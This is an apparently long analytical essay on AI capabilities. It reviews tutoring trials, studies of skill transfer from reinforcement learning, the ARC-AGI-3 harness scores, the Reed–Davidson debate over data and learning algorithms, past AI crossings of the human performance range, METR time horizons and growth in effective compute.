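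Caring for a pupil over several years is the part of teaching that these trials measured least. Wang and colleagues asked pupils whether their tutor cared how well they did in mathematics and found no significant effect of Tutor CoPilot, but few pupils had the same tutor often enough to form much of a relationship. LearnLM had no record of earlier chats, so it couldn't greet a returning pupil by name and ask how she was getting on, as one tutor liked to do. A teacher who has known a pupil for three years may notice that she has stopped trying and find out why. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether an AI system could do that.

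### Whether AI already surpasses ordinary teaching

The argument that AI systems teach better than human teachers starts from the teaching most people actually get. A pupil stuck on her homework at nine in the evening rarely has an expert tutor available, so her alternative to AI may be a textbook or nothing. In the GRE trial, an hour with Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model, cost about seven cents, while Northcutt and colleagues put the price of an hour with a human tutor at $75. The model's students made gains that passed the test for equivalence with human tutors. If AI can teach as well as a private tutor, and private tutors teach better than classes, it seems to follow that AI teaches better than classes. The Harvard result is consistent with this, and the effects in Nigeria were about twice the median for education trials in poorer countries.

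But that argument combines a result from a single hour with results from tutoring that may last for months. An AI tutor that teaches as well as a person for an hour may not do so for a year, once the novelty wears off and the pupil has to decide each evening whether to use it.

| Trial | Who taught with AI | Compared with | Length of teaching | Last unaided test with a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
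| Bastani and colleagues | AI during practice | Textbook and notes | Four 90-minute sessions | Exam after practice |
| De Simone and colleagues | AI with teachers' guidance | No extra lessons | Six weeks | School exam at the end of the year |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT, used freely | The same task without AI | 35 minutes | One week later |
| Wang and colleagues | Human tutors with AI | Human tutors alone | Seven weeks | End of the session |
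| LearnLM and Eedi | AI with tutors' supervision | Human tutors alone, or hints | Seven weeks | Next topic |
| Miller and Kestin | AI with a lecturer's notes | Active-learning class | Single lessons | Immediately afterwards |
| Northcutt and colleagues | AI alone | Expert tutors, or videos | One hour | Immediately afterwards |

Only Contractor and Reyes brought people back specifically to test how much they remembered, and they waited just a week. The gains could disappear later, as most of the effects of AI persuasion did within about ten months. The studies also covered a narrow range of subjects, mostly using tests with definite right answers. The LearnLM team warns that its results provide little evidence about history or literature, where pupils have to interpret and argue.

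A trial that settled the question would also have to be large. A standard rule of thumb is that reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people in each group. A good AI tutor and a good human tutor might differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, which would take about 1,600 pupils in each group to detect. The LearnLM trial had 74 pupils in its tutoring group.

The evidence indicates that AI can roughly match expert tutors for an hour of GRE mathematics, and that it produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes in one university physics course. No trial has shown that pupils learn more from a year with an AI teacher than from a year with a human one.

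Northcutt and colleagues defend short trials by arguing that AI improves so quickly that a long trial's results would be out of date. The argument would be stronger if newer models clearly taught better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combines many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons much better than its predecessor. Its explanation is that teaching rarely requires abilities the older models lacked. If that is right, a three-year trial of today's models would still be informative when it ended.

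## Whether gains on narrow tasks add up to general intelligence

AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they can teach GRE mathematics for an hour about as well as expert tutors. Some people take such results as a sign that general intelligence is close. That conclusion could rest on any of three claims:

- **Transfer:** training on one task improves performance on tasks the system didn't practise.
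- **Coverage:** developers can train a system on so many tasks that together they make up most intellectual work.
- **Efficient learning:** the system can learn a new task from about as much experience as a person would need.

A system could cover every existing kind of intellectual task without learning efficiently or transferring skills from one task to another. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of task, and an engineer can build a training exercise for each in a week. Two thousand engineers would finish in about a year, even if practice at one task never helped with another. But the system would be no use for a newly invented kind of task. An efficient learner could pick up new tasks quickly but, like a baby, might start out unable to do anything useful.

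In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than the skills themselves. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from that experience. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after 200 games and another needs 20,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet argued that developers can give a system almost any skill with enough practice, so a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how the system got it.

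In his Forethought essay on data, Tom Davidson also distinguishes a trained network from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine without years of retraining, but the brain that learned physics could have learned medicine instead. The transformer, which researchers developed for text, turned out to work for images, sound and robot control as well.

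Language models blur this distinction because a trained model can learn from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt explains an invented card game and shows a few hands, the model may be able to play it without any change to its parameters. Davidson thinks in-context learning is already much more efficient and flexible than training from scratch, although it still has serious weaknesses.

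### A common factor in many models' scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index summarises this pattern by giving each model a single number. It uses benchmark stitching, which Genewein and colleagues recommend for making forecasts from different models' scores on different benchmarks. The method assumes that a model has a capability C, that a benchmark has a difficulty D, and that

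expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that come closest to reproducing all the known scores.

For example, suppose a is 1 for both of the benchmarks below, and nobody has tested the oldest model on the hard one or the newest on the easy one.

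| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Newest | not tested | 88% | 4 |

The middle model connects the two benchmarks because it was tested on both. It is 2 units above the oldest model and 2 below the newest, so the newest must be 4 above the oldest, although those two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark. On Epoch's own scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

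The index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If that were badly wrong, the predicted scores would often miss, so a good fit is evidence that models' abilities rise and fall together. It isn't evidence that one ability improves another. Suppose a model's score in each subject depends only on how many pages it has read about that subject:

| Model | Pages on mathematics | Pages on law | Mathematics score | Law score |
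|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 1 million | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | 10 million | 10 million | 45% | 50% |
| Large | 100 million | 100 million | 70% | 70% |

The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor would explain all of them. But if we gave the small model another 99 million pages on mathematics, its mathematics score would rise to 70% and its law score would stay at 30%. Developers of real models also usually train larger models on more of everything. To find out whether skills transfer between subjects, we have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

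### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

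| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

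Reinforcement learning improved all eight scores outside mathematics, including three not shown here, while imitation made six of them worse. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the model's internal activity and word choice much more than reinforcement learning had, even on subjects unrelated to the training.

They summarised transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, they reported 80% for other reasoning tasks. But most of that came from the planning test, where the score rose to six times its original value. Without that test, the published scores give a figure of about 15%.

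Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same mathematics problems and the same Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, their model scored 66.1% on the planning test, almost the same as in the original experiment, but their untrained model scored 54.3% rather than 10.7%. The untrained model could probably already do much of the planning but, in the original experiment, often gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. If so, most of the gain in the largest apparent case of transfer came from better formatting of answers.

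Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same problems. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
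| ToolUse (using software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, though some of the changes were tiny. Gemma's results are less informative than Qwen's because Gemma learned little mathematics, so it had little to transfer. Its developers had also trained it to follow instructions beforehand, whereas Qwen had only been pretrained. Even so, Qwen's losses show that reinforcement learning on mathematics can damage other abilities.

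Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating a solution as a choice of strategy followed by the work of carrying it out. Training on mathematics favours strategies that succeed on mathematics, and the preference spreads to tasks that look similar to the model. In an idealised version of their theory, the model keeps only the favoured strategies, in their original proportions. Its chance of choosing a suitable strategy on a new task then becomes

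(original chance of a strategy that is both favoured and suitable) / (original chance of any favoured strategy)

Suppose a model facing a scheduling problem tries every case 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and asks the user for missing information the other 20%. Suppose also that training on mathematics stops it from asking but leaves the ratio between the first two strategies unchanged. On a problem that requires trying every case, the chance that the model does so rises from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%. On a problem that requires asking the user, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another without teaching the model any new strategy.

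To look for this effect, the researchers collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from each version of Qwen and classified the strategies used. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not be new, because the original model might use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

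Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model improved at mathematics after practising any of four subjects, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly by practising those. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), practice at picking the best of several answers to mathematics problems also helped with picking the best program, but practice with programs helped little with mathematics. The direction seems to depend on the experiment. Cheng and colleagues found that adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 33.1% to 46.2%.

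*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved a model's mathematics and programming nearly as much as training it on mathematics did. Chatting is an unlikely way to learn mathematics. The model had probably learned the mathematics during pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning made it more likely to use that learning. A gain across many subjects may therefore mean that a model has become better at using what it learned in pretraining, not that it learned something in one subject that applies to the rest.

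### Working habits that carried over

Training on longer tasks has more potential to improve other kinds of work, because tasks as different as writing a report and repairing a program both require planning, keeping track of requirements and checking the result. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

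The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed. Since the net gain was about 42 problems, it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if training had made no difference.

The trained model also worked differently, and the same habit of checking helped it in both software and office tasks. It ran a standard test program in 73% of its attempts, compared with 37.5% for the original model, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. In one software task, the original model moved some functions and checked that they were available in their new place, but left other parts of the program calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them. In an office task, the original model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue, whereas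 the trained model compared two views of the data before relying on them.

Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which supplies training data, and their result comes from a single training run. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model to imitate 3,000 transcripts in which another company's model, Kimi K2.6, successfully completed office work. The model may have learned good habits from those transcripts, but the researchers didn't test it after that stage alone.

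In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning, without an imitation stage, to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model received partial credit for meeting some of the requirements but no reward if it broke something that had worked before. After training, it improved on all six programming benchmarks the researchers tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of multi-hour projects unlike anything in the training, but the set had only 20 projects, and the model went from completing one to completing five.

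On one of these benchmarks, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues therefore think the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and mainly learned to finish work. This supports transfer between different kinds of programming, a much smaller step than from office work to software.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, says that large-scale practice at programming also improved the model's performance in mathematics, general reasoning and other tasks. It isn't yet clear which kinds of practice transfer best. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes agents trained in one of four simulated environments, such as an online shop or a puzzle about pushing boxes, and tested in the other three. It identifies the amount of information in each situation and the difficulty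 of planning as the main influences on transfer but, according to Ritchie and colleagues, tested only the first by experiment.

### Uneven abilities and slow learning

If skills transferred strongly between tasks, a system that is very good at some kinds of intellectual work should be at least decent at most others. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models' abilities are far more uneven than that. He points out that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and could still lose at noughts and crosses. He concludes that models become good at what they have a chance to practise. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, but that would count against his explanation only if their developers hadn't trained them on those tasks.

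Uneven abilities are compatible with a strong common factor. We find the factor by comparing models with each other, but we call a model uneven because of how it compares with people. If every model were equally bad at noughts and crosses, the game wouldn't affect their ranking.

Current AI systems also need much more experience than people do to learn a skill. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the robotaxi company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more data. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because a 16-year-old has already spent more than 70,000 waking hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and Chollet's measure would count that experience too.

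Davidson agrees that AI systems learn less efficiently than people and apply what they learn less well to new situations. He expects AI systems as a group to become as productive at AI research as human researchers while still having these weaknesses, because they will make up for them with speed, knowledge and numbers. He notes that a model learns how a transformer works from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote after the original paper, rather than from the paper itself, whereas a good researcher could learn a lot from the paper alone.

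Success can also disappear when the task changes slightly. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Maintainers care about more than whether a repair passes the tests.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule and must apply that rule to another grid. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's model scored 98% on it.

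ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim by trying things. People can solve every game, though not necessarily every person can. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, the best result at the time. This score isn't on the same scale as the model's score on the grid puzzles, because the newer benchmark also measures how efficiently the player acts. But the difference is so large that the model's skill at grid puzzles can't have carried over well to the games.

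Models then improved quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it can see of its earlier play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can consult as it works.

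The 37-point gap therefore isn't a gain over time. It suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness was keeping track of a long game, rather than working out the rules. Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's features, so the harness can't be the whole explanation, despite The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

We should use the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, since the others didn't have OpenAI's features. The 99.9% score is reasonable for measuring what an AI system can do, because letting a model keep good notes is like giving a person a notebook. That score is good evidence of general ability if the same features help with many kinds of long tasks. It would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI had designed the features around these games.

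Neither score fully measures what Chollet means by intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 records how many moves a system makes in a game, but not how much practice it had before. Suppose two systems both score 60%, but one has practised on a million similar games and the other has never encountered anything like them. By Chollet's definition, the second is far more intelligent. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and both statements can be true.

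The results show that language models can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. They are weaker evidence about work where feedback is slow or ambiguous, because these games respond immediately to every move and have a definite end.

### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible. He disputes that AI systems will soon reach it in most fields once they can do AI research by themselves in a data centre. His argument has five steps:

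1. Almost every skill takes practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI developers don't have data that would let a model practise.
3. More efficient learning can't make up for this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and AI-written data can't make up for it either.
5. So AI systems will have to get the data by working in the real economy, which takes time.

The transfer experiments partly support the first step. Practice at office work improved the model's programming, so direct practice isn't always necessary. But the gain was only about six points, and the model had already been trained on a lot of code. Reed notes that companies build their training exercises one at a time. One developer says an engineer spends about a week on an exercise to fix a single weakness in a model. Reed thinks that if skills transferred well, companies would have shown this by now.

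On the second step, Reed distinguishes records of people doing a task from writing about it. A program is the product of a programmer's work, so a model that learns to predict programs is learning to program, whereas a biography of a president only describes the job. He compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also gives the example of the card game Dominion, for which people have written plenty of strategy advice. He says Claude can write compelling advice too, but still doesn't play the game well. He thinks models are in the same position for most other work as they would be for programming if the internet had never existed.

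The third step is weaker than it looks. A system that learns efficiently still needs data, but the data for most existing jobs could be collected quite easily by recording the people who do them every day. Reed's examples include raising money for a company and negotiating with an armed group, which are private but could be recorded. The step is much stronger for work whose results nobody has seen. For example, there is no data on how a new kind of drone performs in battle if nobody has built the drone.

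Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. The first is that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulation of unfamiliar work was realistic, so they might only get better at passing their own tests. His title comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He also argues, more tentatively, that some information doesn't exist until people act. Whether customers will prefer a new product depends on choices they haven't made, so even a very intelligent simulator would have to guess. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans for weeks but his plans fail within minutes of meeting real opponents.

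He makes the same objection to the idea that AI researchers could invent an algorithm that learns new work as it goes along. To tell which of two such algorithms is better, the researchers would need to test them on a wide range of real problems.

### Davidson's reply about learning algorithms

Davidson's essay answers this kind of objection, though it doesn't mention Reed by name. He agrees that trained networks apply their skills poorly to new kinds of task, and that practice at one task seems to transfer only a little to others. But he argues that AI researchers only have to find an algorithm that can learn each job from about as much data as a person needs, rather than a trained network that can already do every job. He adds that learning algorithms usually carry over well from one field to another.

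He gives evolution as a precedent. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna and were never selected for skill at algebra, but people can learn string theory. AI companies, unlike evolution, could test directly whether an algorithm's abilities carry over to new tasks. They could develop it on mathematics and programming, try it on the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and awkward government computer systems, and keep changing it until it learned all of them well. Success across such different tasks would be evidence that it could also learn work that isn't done on a computer.

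The system would still need some real data, but Davidson thinks people could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer that also serves their competitors. Davidson suggests they could let an AI system learn from the records on the condition that what it learns is used only in their own business.

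The precedents don't quite fit Davidson's argument, which needs an algorithm that carries over from tasks on a computer to messy work among people. AlphaZero's algorithm carried over from chess to Go, but both games have exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play them millions of times. Human brains evolved in the physical world, among other animals and people, and later proved good at abstract subjects, which is transfer in the opposite direction. Davidson's case is strongest for office work, which is close to the tasks he would test on.

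Reed told Transformer that collecting the data would go less smoothly. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he would expect the first attempt to fail, and researchers would then need time to learn how to use this kind of data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, sees a similar problem today. His exercises on defending against attacks need experts in carrying out such attacks, and there are few to hire. Self-driving cars also suggest that progress could be slow. Their developers could practise in simulation but still needed many years on real roads, because each mistake there can be dangerous.

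### A test that would decide between them

Reed and Davidson could both accept almost any result from today's models. If a model does badly at a new job, Davidson can say that its learning algorithm isn't efficient yet. If it does well, Reed can say that its developers found the right data. To decide between them, we would have to measure how much experience a system needs to learn work that is new to it.

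Suppose people who decide insurance claims usually become competent after 500 supervised cases. Researchers could take a learning algorithm developed only on digital tasks and, without changing it further, give the resulting system the same 500 cases and corrections from a supervisor. The cases would have to come from confidential files so that they couldn't have been in the training data. The system would then handle new claims, and the researchers would count how many of its decisions were overturned on appeal over the next year.

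If the AI system needed about as many cases as a person, and the same was true in several unrelated jobs, Davidson would be right about learning algorithms. If it needed half a million cases, or did well on simulated claims but not on real ones, that would support Reed. The delay before appeals are decided is part of the test because Reed's argument is about work whose results take time to appear.

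An easier but less decisive test would be to measure how much new data developers need to bring a model up to a fixed standard at each additional skill. That amount should stay high in fields with few records if Reed is right, and fall steeply as learning algorithms improve if Davidson is right. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, but that doesn't settle the question, because the companies may be paying more for each skill or teaching many more skills.

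## How fast the human range could be crossed

Computers took 40 or 49 years to get from beginner to champion at chess, depending on which endpoint is used. The first complete chess program, in 1957, played about as well as a human beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but a player can win one match without being stronger overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006 as the endpoint, when a program's rating first exceeded every human player's.

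We can also measure the time from when a machine matches the best people to when it is clearly ahead of them. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top human level. But five months after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him. Whether AI crossed the human range at Go slowly or quickly may therefore depend on which period is measured.

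### How wide the human range is

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have the same brain parts, perhaps with minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. He thought the gap looks large to us only because we spend our lives among people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw a diagram of Yudkowsky's that made this comparison in 2006, and said Einstein belonged far to the right.

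Many readers took this to mean that AI would pass from the lowest human level to the highest almost at once. The essay doesn't say how long that would take, and two designs can be very similar even if engineers need decades to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated the time, but that it was still a small part of AI's 75-year history.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide if we measure what people can do. It cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Chess ratings also suggest a wide range, from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player. If the rating formula held over such a large gap, the beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen.

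The similarity of human brains doesn't settle how hard it is to cross the range of human ability. Every generation is born with some harmful new mutations, so people's abilities would vary even if a better brain were extremely hard to design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to build. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain may have much the same structure as a living person's. That similarity doesn't show that it would be easy to improve an AI from the brain-dead person's level to the living person's.

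Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found Yudkowsky's argument intuitively powerful but the record of past crossings also convincing. That record now covers chess, Go, draughts (Grace), the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020) and two cases of image recognition.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
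| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Superhuman, 2018 | about 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The last two rows show only partial crossings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs that diagnose the disease from photographs of the eye started close to expert level, so the ten years cover only the last part of the range. The ImageNet crossing was short partly because hardly anyone practises the task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five volunteers, whose median accuracy was 81%. Its upper limit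 came from one trained person, whose error rate was 5.1%, and someone with years of practice might have done much better.

Chess programs seem to have improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human players. Their top rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, though the early ratings are rough.

These histories count against the idea that AI always crosses the human range in days or weeks. They are weaker evidence about the future, because most of the tasks are games and people wrote a separate program for each. Language models went from school arithmetic to open research problems in about five years. AI Impacts also acknowledges that past crossings would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

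### How METR measures a time horizon

We can't apply the same method to most intellectual work, because research and programming have no equivalent of a chess rating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

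METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.86:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
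|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | 1.5% |

This "16-hour" model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its 80% horizon is only 3.2 hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, while the model may need only a few minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

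Estimates of long time horizons are unreliable because the tests contain too few hard tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. Suppose only four tasks take a person about 32 hours, and that the model's results on these four determine its horizon. If it completes two of them, its horizon is 32 hours. If it completes a third by luck, the same curve gives about 115 hours, more than triple the first estimate.

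### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double about seven times to reach that length (2⁷ = 128). How long that takes depends on which past trend we extend.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's January 2026 figure for progress since 2024 | 89 days | about 20 months |
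| Later estimates by Anthropic and others | about 4 months | 28 months |
| METR's longer trend, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 49 months |

Counted from March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, these periods end in late 2027, mid-2028 and spring 2030. These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts, because the starting point is a lower bound from the least reliable part of METR's scale and the trends may not continue.

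The result also depends on the success rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, reaching 2,000 hours takes about 2.3 more doublings, which adds roughly seven months at the fastest rate and 16 at the slowest. An employer who needs a year-long project finished would probably want a success rate higher than 80%.

Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to fail. If a system has the same chance of ruining its work in every hour and can't repair the damage, it can complete half of all 16-hour tasks with a failure chance of about 4% per hour. To complete half of all 2,000-hour tasks, it would have to reduce that chance to about 0.035%. Progress could be much faster than this suggests if models learn to notice and repair their own mistakes, because an error would no longer end the attempt.

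Even a reliable 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't show that a system was superhuman. METR's tasks have definite results, whereas a year of real work includes changes of plan and disagreements about what the result should be. A system could also complete a task that takes a skilled person a year without doing it better than that person would. Testing directly at this length would be very expensive, because timing one person on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 50 years of skilled labour.

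### More computing power and more copies

AI developers have improved their systems partly by using more computing power and partly by using it better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing power go three times as far. Together these give

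1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to ten. The result is the yearly growth in effective compute, the amount of computing power that would have the same effect without the better algorithms. If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

A large increase in effective compute doesn't necessarily make a model's answers much better. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from data they cite that a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). At that rate, tenfold growth in effective compute each year would add about 15 points a year. Epoch's own trend is 14 to 15 points a year, so exponential growth in effective compute seems to have produced steady growth in the index.

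By the same calculation, if spending on hardware stopped growing but the other two trends continued, each year effective compute would grow 4.5-fold and the index would rise by about 10 points. Progress would slow by a third. It might slow by more, because some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models.

Spending could stop growing for practical reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Investment in AI also can't grow faster than the whole economy forever.

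Digital systems also have the advantage that they can be copied, even if they are no cleverer than people. A developer can copy a trained model with all its skills in minutes, whereas a surgeon's successors each need years of training. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last decade continued for another, the number of copies we could run would grow by a factor larger than the world's population. They warn that better models may each use far more computing power, which would reduce the number.

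Copies of an AI system are most useful when work divides into independent parts, such as separate attempts to prove a theorem, and much less useful when each step depends on the last.

Thinking faster helps with work done in sequence, but only until something else takes most of the time. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for experiments. An AI system that did the thinking and programming ten times as fast would finish in 46 days. Even if it did them instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is only two and a half times as fast.

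### How long it takes to find out

The time it takes to check an attempt varies enormously between kinds of work. The durations below are examples.

| Check | Time for one result | Results in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker on a short proof | 5 minutes | about 105,000 |
| Tests on a large program | 1 hour | 8,760 |
| Small experiment in training AI | 1 week | 52 |
| Trial of a teaching method | One school term | 3 |
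| Drug trial | 5 years | 0.2 |

If a system needs 20 rounds of trial and correction to surpass people, it could finish in under two hours with the proof checker, but would need nearly seven years with the school trials and a century with the drug trials. More copies would allow more trials at once, which would help if the system could plan them all in advance, but not if each trial depended on the result of the one before.

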